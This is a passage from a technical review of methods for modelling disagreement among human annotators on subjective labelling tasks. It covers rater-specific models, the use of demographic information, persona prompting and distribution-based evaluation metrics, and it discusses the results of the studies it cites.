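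NUTMEG instead estimates one true answer per group and how often each rater answers carelessly. In a simulation, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated with the real values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true answer for everyone. The simulation favours NUTMEG because it was built so that all careful members of a group agree. Real groups are far less uniform, as the ratings of offensive comments from 21 countries showed. NUTMEG also needs data from each group. If each item gets labels from five random raters, about a third of items (0.8⁵) will have none from a group that makes up 20% of raters.

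Methods that estimate true answers also have difficulty with rating scales. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) explains that Dawid-Skene treats the points of a scale as unrelated categories and needs K(K − 1) error rates per rater for K categories. A yes-or-no label requires 2 error rates per rater and a five-point scale requires 20, which is more than the number of items many raters label. Dawid-Skene also does not account for how difficult an item is.

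### One output per rater

Dawid-Skene produces cleaner labels, on which developers then train an aggregate model. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, left the labels as they were and predicted each rater's answer. A shared encoder (the language model BERT) turns a text into 768 numbers, h, and each rater j has separate weights:

P(rater j says "hateful") = σ(wj0 + wj1h1 + ... + wj768h768)

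All raters' labels train the encoder, but only rater j's labels train the weights wj. A majority vote over all the predicted labels gives one answer for a new text.

They tested this model on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social media posts labelled by 18 people, who gave about 4,800 labels each. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

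| Model | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the majority label | 57.3 | Not reported |
| A complete model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Shared encoder, one layer with 18 outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Shared encoder, 18 separate layers | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The last model gained 2.2 points over the majority-label baseline, but this is weak evidence that modelling individuals helps. The two shared-encoder models can represent the same predictions, because a layer with 18 outputs has separate weights for each output. The 2.6-point difference between them must therefore come from details of training, which could also account for the smaller gain over the baseline.

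On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts labelled for emotions by 82 people, the model with separate outputs beat the baseline on two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the model beat the baseline on four of the six, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

The clearer advantage was in predicting disagreement. On the hate corpus, the variance of the 18 predicted labels correlated better with the raters' real disagreement than two standard measures of a model's confidence did. The predicted labels also varied more on posts the model got wrong (mean variance 0.170, against 0.049 on posts it got right), so a platform could send the most divisive posts to human moderators. Training with separate outputs took 22 minutes instead of 20, while training a complete model for each rater took 158.

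### One vector per rater

Crowdsourced datasets often have hundreds of raters who each label only a few dozen items, too few to train 769 weights. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, therefore gave all raters the same output layer and represented each rater by a learned vector aj. Their model, AART, adds this vector to the text's vector before classification. Training minimises

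prediction error + λ × (length of the rater vectors) + α × (contrastive loss)

The second term keeps the vectors short, so a rater with little data stays close to the average. The contrastive loss pulls two raters' vectors together when the raters give a text the same label and pushes them apart when the labels differ.

The researchers compared AART with two other models, one trained on majority labels and one with a separate output for each rater. The first three rows of the table weight all raters equally, while the last three weight all labels equally, which gives more influence to raters who labeled more items.

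| Data | Majority label | One output per rater | AART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, average F1 per rater | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony, average F1 per rater | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets, average F1 per rater | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Offensive tweets, F1 over all labels | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony, F1 over all labels | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets, F1 over all labels | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

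The model with one output per rater improved predictions over all labels but did worse for the average rater, because many raters had given few labels. The offensive tweets had 819 raters, who gave about 60 labels each. AART improved both the score over all labels and the score for the average rater on all three datasets, though its 1.1-point gain for the average rater on irony is within the variation between training runs. The three models predicted the majority label about equally well.

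AART's vectors may capture less about each rater than their length suggests. The paper's description implies that the shared output layer is a single linear layer. If so, adding a rater's vector shifts that rater's scores equally for every text, just as the "EU" vector shifted the predicted risk of every hazard equally. AART could then learn that one rater is stricter than another, but not that one objects to swearing and the other to sexism. Its gains would come from learning how strict each rater is overall, which accounts for much of the variation between individuals' offensiveness ratings.

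To predict that raters rank texts differently, a model must let the rater's vector interact with the text, for example by adding a term aj·(Vh), where V is a matrix that all raters share. A rater whose vector has a large value for sexism would then react more strongly only to sexist texts.

More recent models go further and change how the text itself is processed for each rater. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Ignatev and colleagues (2025) that replaces stored rater vectors with small adapters generated by a second network, called a hypernetwork. The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

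Wj = W + BjAj

A rank-4 LoRA adapter for a 768 by 768 matrix has 6,144 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. The hypernetwork learns from all raters how to produce adapters, so developers don't have to train a separate adapter for each rater.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

Some uses require only the range of opinion and not who holds which view. The simplest way to learn it is to train on soft labels. If q(k) is the observed share of raters who chose answer k and p(k) the predicted share, training minimises the cross-entropy

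−Σ q(k) ln p(k)

A model can learn the spread of ratings by minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ q(k) ln p(k), where q(k) is the share of raters who chose label k and p(k) is the model's predicted probability for that label. If seven of ten raters call a comment offensive, the best prediction is 0.7, while training on the majority label pushes the prediction towards 1. Many models instead minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q(k) ln[q(k)/p(k)]. The two losses differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so they have the same best solution.

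Both losses ignore the order of the points on a scale. Suppose all raters score a comment 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. One model puts 60% on 0 and 40% on 1, and another puts 60% on 0 and 40% on 4. The two models have the same cross-entropy (0.51), although the second is much further off. The earth mover's distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual cumulative shares at each point, giving 0.4 for the first model and 1.6 for the second.

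Other models predict a single measure of disagreement. In *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), Wan, Kim and Kang trained the language model RoBERTa on five datasets to predict from text the share of raters who did not choose the majority label. They concluded that disagreement is predictable, but their results for text alone don't always support this. In one dataset, five raters judged which of two actions was less ethical, so this share could only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The model's mean squared error was 0.165, whereas always guessing 0.2 would have given at most 0.04.

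*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) compared two ways of predicting the variance of an item's ratings. One predicts the variance directly, and the other predicts the full distribution of ratings and calculates the variance from it. The baseline learned from ratings reduced to two categories. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and observed variance.

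| Data | Two categories | Variance predicted directly | Full distribution (earth mover's distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts, about 4 raters each | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Hate speech, about 11 raters each | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Toxic comments, mostly 5 raters each | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Using the full scale improved the ordering of items only slightly and the accuracy of the predicted values more. On the five-point toxicity scale, the mean squared error fell from 2.20 to 1.01 with direct prediction and to 1.18 with the full distribution.

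These correlations understate how well the models predict real disagreement, because a variance calculated from a few ratings is noisy. If ratings follow a bell curve, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance with 5 raters and 45% with 11. This may be why the correlations were highest for hate speech.

Variance doesn't show whether raters form two opposing camps, so Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an opposition index:

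2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half the high end, and 0.44 when a third choose each part of the scale. For items with an observed index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. The researchers suggest that such items are rare in the training data, that careless answers inflate the index, and that some opposition between raters comes from their beliefs, which the text doesn't reveal.

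Small panels alone could produce much of the gap. If 80% of people give a comment the lowest rating and 20% the highest, its true index is 0.4, but four random raters will split evenly about 15% of the time, giving an observed index of 1. A prediction of 0.4 is still correct in those cases.

Some models learn individuals and distributions together. The approach that Xu and Jurgens describe adds the error in predicting each rater's label to a penalty for the distance between the predicted and observed distributions:

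error on individual labels + λ × distance between distributions

A larger λ gives more weight to matching the overall range of opinion.

### Clustering raters by agreement

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, sort raters into a few clusters when a dataset contains nothing about them but an anonymous identifier. Their method has four steps:

1. For every pair of raters, measure their agreement on the items both labelled, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (or the overlap between their labels, if an item can have several).
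2. Subtract the agreement from 1 to get a distance, and group nearby raters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Give each item one label per cluster, usually the majority label among that cluster's members.
4. Train a model with one output per cluster instead of one per rater.

The method sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of raters on any item, which is usually three. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, it sorted 11 raters into groups of three, three and five.

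The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, mostly African, labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. In 25, every rater labelled every item, so each rater formed a cluster of one. For the other 15, the table averages the published scores of the models with a shared encoder and separate output layers. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category.

| Task | Majority label | One output per rater | One output per cluster |
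|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (4 datasets) | 38 | 40 | 62 |
| Emotion (5 datasets) | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| Hate speech (6 datasets) | 64 | 71 | 72 |

The large gain for sentiment comes mainly from baselines that failed to train. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, 66% of posts are neutral. A model that always answers "neutral" gets an F1 of about 80 for that category and 0 for the other two, for a macro F1 of 26.5, which is exactly what the majority-label model scored. The Nigerian Pidgin baseline of 23.5 also matches the score from always choosing the most common label. Belay and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, and better settings might have let these baselines train properly. For emotion and hate speech, modeling clusters of raters worked only slightly better than modeling individual raters, though it took less compute to train when there were many raters.

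All the scores measure how well the combined prediction matches the majority label, so they don't measure how well each cluster's output predicts its own members' ratings. Predicting those ratings would be the main reason to keep the clusters' views separate.

### Raters with few ratings or none

A deployed model will mostly serve people who rated nothing in its training data.

| Model | Rater with few ratings | Rater never seen before |
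|---|---|---|
| Hidden true answer | Unreliable error rates, unless the model pulls them towards the pool's average | Average error rates |
| One output per rater | Poorly trained output | No output of their own, only the combined vote |
| One vector per rater | Vector stays close to the average | Average vector until they rate something |
| Distribution of ratings | Same prediction as for everyone | Same prediction as for everyone |
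| Clusters of raters | Uncertain cluster | No cluster until they rate items that others have rated |

To test the effect of having few ratings, Mokhberian and colleagues compared accuracy for the quarter of raters with the fewest labels with accuracy for everyone else. On the offensive tweets, the gap was 0.14 for the model with one output per rater, 0.06 for AART and 0.03 for the majority-label model. They describe AART as the fairest of the three models, although it had the smallest gap only on the other two datasets.

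Clustering needs enough shared items to measure agreement. If two raters agree on 70% of 20 shared items, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a new rater could easily end up in the wrong cluster. Belay and colleagues leave open how to place raters who share no items with others.

With rater vectors, developers can ask a new person for a few ratings and fit only that person's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. How many ratings this takes depends on what the vector has to capture. If general severity accounts for 40% of the variation in ratings, as it roughly does for offensiveness, the reliability of a person's average over n ratings is

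0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/n)

That is 0.77 for 5 ratings and 0.93 for 20. Learning which items a person judges differently from others takes far more ratings, as suggested by the 300 or more judgements used for each individual face model. For a new user who has given their age or gender but no ratings, a model could start from the average vector of raters in the same group, which helps only if people in that group tend to answer alike.

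## When information about a rater's group improves prediction

Some researchers report that giving a model each rater's age, gender, race or similar details reduces its errors by 10% or more. Others find that these details don't improve a model already trained on each rater's own answers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what information the baseline models already had, whether the test raters also appeared in the training data, and whether the studies scored predictions of individual ratings or of averages.

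### Models that improved with group information

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict how offensive an individual rater would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The dataset had 107,620 comments with five ratings each, and each rater had rated about 20 comments. They put a plain-English description of the rater before each comment, with demographic details, answers to a short survey about online life (such as whether toxic posts are a problem), or both.

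| Input | Average error on individual ratings (points) |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and rater number | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Comment, demographics, survey answers and rater number | 0.74 |

Adding demographics reduced the error by 10%, and adding both demographics and survey answers reduced it by 22%. But adding only the rater's gender raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, even though a model can ignore an unhelpful input. The error therefore seems to vary between training runs by about as much as demographics reduced it.

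The failure of rater numbers is also specific to this model. A rater's number carries no information for a language model before training, and 20 ratings provide little evidence of what "rater 4,127" is like. An earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, which Fleisig and colleagues use for comparison, learns a vector for each rater. On the same data, its error was 0.81 with demographics alone and 0.61 with raters' identities added.

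A second part of the system predicts which group a comment targets, so the first part can predict how members of that group would rate it. The error in predicting these members' average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. A moderator could use such predictions to find comments that most people accept but the targeted group does not. However, the system named exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 comments the researchers checked.

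Xu and colleagues built group information into the structure of their model, DEM-MoE. It is a mixture of experts, a network with many small subnetworks (the experts) and a gate that selects a few of them for each prediction. The input x joins three vectors, one each for the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. The gate computes

p = softmax(Wx + b)

where softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1. The model keeps the two or three experts with the largest shares and adds up their outputs, weighted by those shares. Raters from similar groups can therefore share experts.

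DEM-MoE had lower errors than all the competing models for every demographic group on a large set of toxicity ratings, and for most groups on offensive comments and on conversations between doctors and patients. It did worse on chatbot safety, where demographics barely predicted the ratings. These comparisons test DEM-MoE's design more than the value of demographic information, because Gordon and colleagues' model, the most similar competitor, also received rater identities and demographics. To measure what demographics add, researchers would have to compare DEM-MoE with a version that keeps the rater vectors but drops the demographic ones.

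Other researchers also report gains. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, introduce DiADEM, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute. Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues (2025), in *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, combined text with information about raters and found that a mix of demographic factors improved predictions on four tasks. NUTMEG's advantage over older methods, described earlier, was shown with simulated raters.

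### Models that gained nothing

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, started from a stronger baseline, the model with a shared encoder and a separate output layer for each rater. They added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the raters' layers, and trained the model on ratings from 5,002 people in the same toxicity data that Fleisig and colleagues used. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups.

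| Raters | No group layers, F1 | Real groups, F1 | Shuffled groups, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

None of the differences was significant. Without the control, the one-point gain for young raters in the last row might have looked like an effect of age, but random groups produced the same gain.

The design left little room for group information to improve prediction. The group layers are linear, and if each rater's layer is linear too, it can already express anything the two layers express together. Group layers could then help only by pooling ratings from members of the same group. The researchers also used single attributes and general comments, and they expect group information to help more with comments about the groups in question.

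In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people in the United States. They fine-tuned it on the text alone or on the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both. When the model was tested on new texts rated by people in the training data, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. Identifying numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to those numbers brought no further improvement.

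When the test contained only new raters, the gain from demographics almost disappeared. The researchers suspected that the model had been using demographic profiles to recognise individuals, which is possible if, for example, only one rater is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. Among familiar raters, they found large gains for people whose combination of attributes was unique, but no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

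The test with new raters was demanding because the model was trained on offensiveness ratings from only 183 people, too few to estimate most group differences well. But demographics did not improve predictions of sentiment either, even with 1,036 people in the training data.

### How much a group adds to a person's own ratings

A rough calculation accounts for much of the conflict. Suppose that raters' general levels make up 40% of the variance in ratings, as they roughly do for offensiveness, and that knowing a rater's group explains 2 of those 40 percentage points. That corresponds to a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups. If a model knows each item's average and has n earlier ratings from the person, the expected squared error of its next prediction is

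0.6 + 0.6a/(na + 0.6)

Here a is the variance in general levels that remains to be explained, 0.40 without the group and 0.38 with it.

| Earlier ratings from this person | Squared error, group unknown | Squared error, group known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| 20 | 0.628 | 0.628 |

Knowing a rater's group slightly improves predictions for someone with no previous ratings, but doesn't help for someone who has already rated 20 items. The raters in the experiment with group layers had about 17 training ratings each, so a null result was likely. However, the calculation covers only how high or low a person's ratings are overall. A few ratings of ordinary comments don't show how someone will react to an insult aimed at their own group, so group membership may still help predict that reaction.

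The calculation also casts doubt on the 10% gain that Fleisig and colleagues found. Cutting error by 10% cuts squared error by about 19%, far more than a gap of this size could produce. Their test set contained new comments, but most of the raters probably also appeared in training, so detailed profiles may have helped the model recognise them.

### The same data split 1,400 ways

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested whether the effect of demographic information on prediction depends on how researchers split their data into training and test sets. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 comments as hateful, unclear or not hateful. They split it at random 1,400 times, always testing on comments and raters absent from training. For each split, they trained one simple classifier on the text alone and another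 on the text and the rater's demographics.

They scored predictions by AUC. With two labels, this is the chance that the model ranks a random hateful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50 out of 100. They measured disagreement about each comment by entropy, which is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly among the labels.

| Property of the split | Correlation with the gain, three labels | Correlation with the gain, "unclear" removed |
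|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in training data | −0.32 | −0.89 |
| Disagreement in test data | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Number of training comments | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Test profiles also present in training | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Demographic information improved prediction most when raters agreed in the training data and disagreed in the test data. The researchers argue that consistent training labels make group patterns easier to learn, while contested test comments leave more for those patterns to explain. With two labels instead of three, disagreement in the test data no longer mattered, perhaps because much of it had involved the "unclear" label. In a regression on the three-label splits, four such properties of the data together explained only 19% of the variation in the improvement.

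For two of the splits, Cai and Zafarani also shuffled the demographic profiles among raters and fine-tuned a stronger model, BERTweet, on the task. Mean disagreement in the "contested" split was 0.21 in training and 0.75 in the test. In the "ordinary" split, it was 0.26 in training and 0.24 in the test.

| Split and model | Text only, AUC | Shuffled demographics, AUC | Real demographics, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
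| Contested, simple classifier | 64.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Contested, BERTweet | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Ordinary, simple classifier | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary, BERTweet | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

Shuffled profiles never improved prediction, so the 1.3-point gain in the first row reflects a real link between profiles and labels. But on the same split, replacing the simple classifier with BERTweet raised the text-only score by 13 points. A developer with a weak text model should improve it before collecting data on raters' race or age.

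### A correction for uncertain cases

These results led Cai and Zafarani to a model that relies on demographics only where the text leaves room for doubt. It first computes scores for each label from the text, ztext. A second network computes a correction r from the text and the rater's demographics, and the final scores are

z = ztext + αr

α = σ((u − τ)/T)

where u is the entropy of the text model's prediction, from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). The threshold τ sets where the correction begins to act, and T sets how sharply it does so. With the values for BERTweet on the hate speech corpus (τ = 0.55, T = 0.08), α is almost 1 when the text model puts the chance of a hateful label at 50%. It is about 0.9 at 80%, 0.27 at 90% and 0.04 at 95%.

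| Data and model | Text only, AUC | Demographics added to the input, AUC | Gated correction, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, ToxDect-RoBERTa | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| Hate speech, BERTweet | 87.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| POPQUORN offensiveness, ToxDect-RoBERTa | 71.7 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| POPQUORN offensiveness, BERTweet | 71.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 |

The gain over text alone was 0.2 to 0.3 points on hate speech and 2.1 to 4.2 points on POPQUORN. Cai and Zafarani point out that POPQUORN has few comments and much disagreement, which weakens text-only models. The POPQUORN test also used raters who had appeared in training, whereas the hate speech test used new raters. POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness raters have 177 demographic profiles, so many profiles must belong to only one rater each. Some of the larger gain may therefore again come from recognising individuals.

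Most of the improvement was on contested comments, and the correction could make predictions worse on comments that everyone labelled the same way. The gate contributed little. Without it, BERTweet's AUC on hate speech was slightly higher (87.5), though its F1 was slightly lower. The main benefit seems to come from keeping the demographic correction separate from the text, so that strong wording doesn't outweigh it.

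### Predicting individuals and predicting averages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that demographics look useless partly because researchers score predictions one rater at a time. If σ² is the variance of the personal part of a rating, the expected squared error on the mean of n raters is

(error in predicting the systematic part)² + σ²/n

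For a single rater, σ² makes small improvements in the first term hard to detect, but its effect shrinks as n grows. In three datasets (DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN), no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item.

The researchers compared language models that received only the text with models that also received a rater's profile and reasoned about how that person might react. They prompted nine models and trained four. The table shows averages across models and datasets.

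| Score | Prompted, text only | Prompted, with profile | Trained, text only | Trained, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Squared error, group averages | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Squared error, whole panel | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

The last row is only weak evidence of group knowledge. Swapping profiles among the raters of an item would leave the panel's predicted average unchanged, so the gain isn't evidence that the model matched the right answers to the right people. Profiles may help just by making the yes-or-no answers vary. If 30% of a panel finds a comment offensive and the model answers "no" for everyone, the squared error is 0.09. If it answers "yes" for a fifth of them, the error is 0.01, even if it picks the wrong people. The models' direct estimates of panel opinion support this reading. The share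 of items for which they estimated that fewer than 10% of people would take offence was 37% without profiles and 26% with them. The true share was 17%.

Identifying the items on which a group departs from its usual pattern is a harder test for a model. In one case, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would find a historically sensitive text offensive, although Japanese raters usually gave lower offensiveness ratings. Across many such cases, prompted models with reasoning beat chance by less than four percentage points when predicting the direction of the difference.

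### Asking a language model to answer as a group member

In persona prompting, a developer describes a person in the prompt and asks a language model how that person would rate an item. This needs no training data. Cai and Zafarani tested three models on POPQUORN and found that adding demographics to the prompt lowered AUC by 2 to 8 points.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available attributes with five small open models. For toxicity, Mistral's agreement with human raters (weighted kappa) rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation. For politeness, adding race reduced Llama's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25 and DeepSeek's from 0.24 to 0.10. The researchers conclude that one to three attributes work best and that adding more makes predictions worse. Chance accounts for some of this pattern.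 Eight attributes yield 56 prompts with three attributes but only one with all eight, and the best of 56 prompts will often beat a single prompt by luck.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the answers of 23 open models with the full distribution of each group's ratings. When the models were given no rater profile, their answers best matched those of White and college-educated raters. The gap between groups arose partly because each text had fewer Black and Asian raters, which made their distributions noisier. It shrank when the researchers equalised the number of raters.

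Adding a profile improved predictions for 10 of 11 base models, which are trained only to continue text. Among 12 instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow requests, it improved predictions for five and worsened them for five. On offensive comments, a Black profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings about 0.3 points further from Black raters' answers on the five-point scale. The next table shows, in points on the same scale, how far each group's average differs from that of all raters and how far the profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

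| Group | Offensiveness, real difference | Offensiveness, shift from profile | Politeness, real difference | Politeness, shift from profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The models exaggerated the real difference for Black raters by half and showed a difference for women where none existed. The profile also tended to raise ratings whichever group it named. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse the match became (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the models had initially rated emails too low, so raising the ratings often improved the match without reflecting the group's views. Developers should therefore correct the overall level of a model's ratings before they judge whether a profile works.

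Larger models agreed better with raters overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller models did. The correlation between model size and gain was 0.02 for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models of late 2026, so their results may not apply to those models.

### Stereotypes and uniform groups

Critics of persona prompting worry that it exaggerates differences between groups and erases differences within them. The figures for women and Black raters support the first worry. On the second, Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on one or two answers. The entropy of their predictions averaged 27% of the maximum, compared with 92% for base models. If a model prompted to answer as a Black woman concentrates its predictions this much, it represents Black women as if they nearly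 all agreed.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) proposes testing whether the groups that disagree most in human data are also furthest apart in persona answers. This would show whether a model identifies which groups differ, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a model that made every gap 50% too large could still pass.

One approach is to make the model reason about the particular text before it answers. Wang and colleagues found that models given only a profile usually predicted no shift from the average, while models that reasoned about the text recovered real group tendencies better. They warn that the reasoning may contain stereotypes. Another approach is to train on individual raters' answers. In experiments with Llama 3, Orlikowski and colleagues found that identifying each rater by number brought the predicted spread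 of ratings closest to the real spread on contested texts. Training on the separate answers of twenty Black women lets a model predict disagreement among them, but it requires ratings from each woman.

### Synthetic ratings for small groups

When a dataset has few raters from a group, developers may be tempted to add ratings from personas. Xu and colleagues compared these ratings with real people's ratings and with a baseline that always predicts the dataset's average.

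| Task | Average error, Llama 3.3 70B personas | Average error, always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot safety (three-point scale) | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |

Llama was the best of the four models the researchers tried, but it still did worse than a constant guess on two tasks. Adding synthetic ratings to DEM-MoE's training data improved predictions for offensiveness and safety, hardly changed them for politeness, and did not improve them for the medical conversations, which depend heavily on personal experience. Randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to add variety, which suggests that the benefit came from having more data rather than from representing missing groups.

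One of Xu and colleagues' training methods gives extra weight to synthetic ratings from rare groups. Researchers are least able to check these ratings because few real members are available for comparison. Adding more synthetic ratings reduces random noise, but if a persona exaggerates a group's view by half, the average of a thousand of its ratings will be off by the same amount. Xu and colleagues advise using synthetic ratings sparingly and never as a substitute for real people.

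### Surveys, past ratings and value profiles

Questions about a person's opinions can replace many demographic ones. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, the most useful single answer was whether someone thought toxic posts were a problem (an error of 0.87), just ahead of race (0.88). Combining that answer with race and social media use lowered the error to 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographics. This fits the earlier finding that raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of racist posts far better than their race did.

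A value profile is a written description of what a person cares about, given to the language model in place of demographics. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that values predict a rater's judgements better than demographic labels do. A person can read such a profile and object to it, which is impossible with a vector of numbers. But a profile that mentions religion or politics discloses information many people would prefer to keep private.

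| Information | Use for prediction | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| One or two demographic attributes | Small gain for new raters, clearer for group averages | Sensitive, but shared with many people |
| Full demographic profile | Often works as an identifier | Can reveal who the rater is |
| Survey answers | About as useful as demographics in one large dataset | Depends on the questions |
| Past ratings | Most useful for that person | Requires linking a person's answers, which may reveal opinions |
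| Value profile | Better than demographic labels | States beliefs openly |

Adding detail to a rater's profile soon makes the rater identifiable. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, fewer than 9% of the full sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one rater. Each combination of answers to the three most useful questions covered 31 raters on average, but the numbers were very uneven, so some people would still be easy to identify.

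Some methods need less information about raters. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) model disagreement between and within groups using only raters' group membership, which they present as less invasive than using details about individuals. Belay and colleagues form their clusters using only anonymous identifiers and ratings.

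To adapt to a new user, a service is usually better off asking for a few ratings than for the user's demographic group. In the calculation above, five ratings reduce the squared error by 31%, compared with 2% for group membership. The service can ask the user to rate comments that reveal how strict they are without touching on religion, sexuality or politics, and store only the resulting estimate. It would still need raters' demographics during testing to check whether its predictions are worse for some groups.

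## Scoring a model when raters disagree

The simplest way to score a model is to count how often it predicts the majority label. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment offensive. A model that predicts a 90 to 10 split and one that predicts 60 to 40 both get the majority label right, so they have the same accuracy, although only the second matches the raters' actual split.

For comments like this, the majority label also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of the public would call the comment offensive, a majority of five randomly chosen people will still call it "not offensive" about 32% of the time, and a perfect model will then be marked wrong.

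Kohli points out that expected calibration error, a common check on a model's confidence, has the same flaw. It compares how confident a model is with how often it is right, and researchers usually count a prediction as right if it matches the majority of raters. Suppose every comment splits a large panel 60 to 40. A model that always gives the majority label 60% confidence matches the majority every time, so its confidence is scored as 40 points too low, while a model that wrongly gives that label 100% confidence gets a perfect score.

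### Comparing whole distributions

Better scores compare the predicted share of raters for each answer k, written p(k), with the observed share q(k). Two of them are cross-entropy and the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), which some of the models described earlier minimise in training. A third adds up the differences between the shares:

Manhattan distance = Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

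*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) also uses a soft Brier score, which squares the differences in the Manhattan formula and so penalises overconfident predictions more heavily. The table shows the scores of four predictions for the comment on which raters split 60 to 40.

| Prediction | Majority label correct? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score |
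|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 10 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 30 to 70 | No | 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 100 to 0 | Yes | Infinite | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The predictions of 90 to 10 and 30 to 70 both miss the true split of 60 to 40 by 30 points, but cross-entropy penalises the first more. Xu and Jurgens cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who criticise cross-entropy for this kind of asymmetry. A perfect prediction also has a cross-entropy of 0.67 here but 0 on a unanimous item, so averages from two datasets are not comparable.

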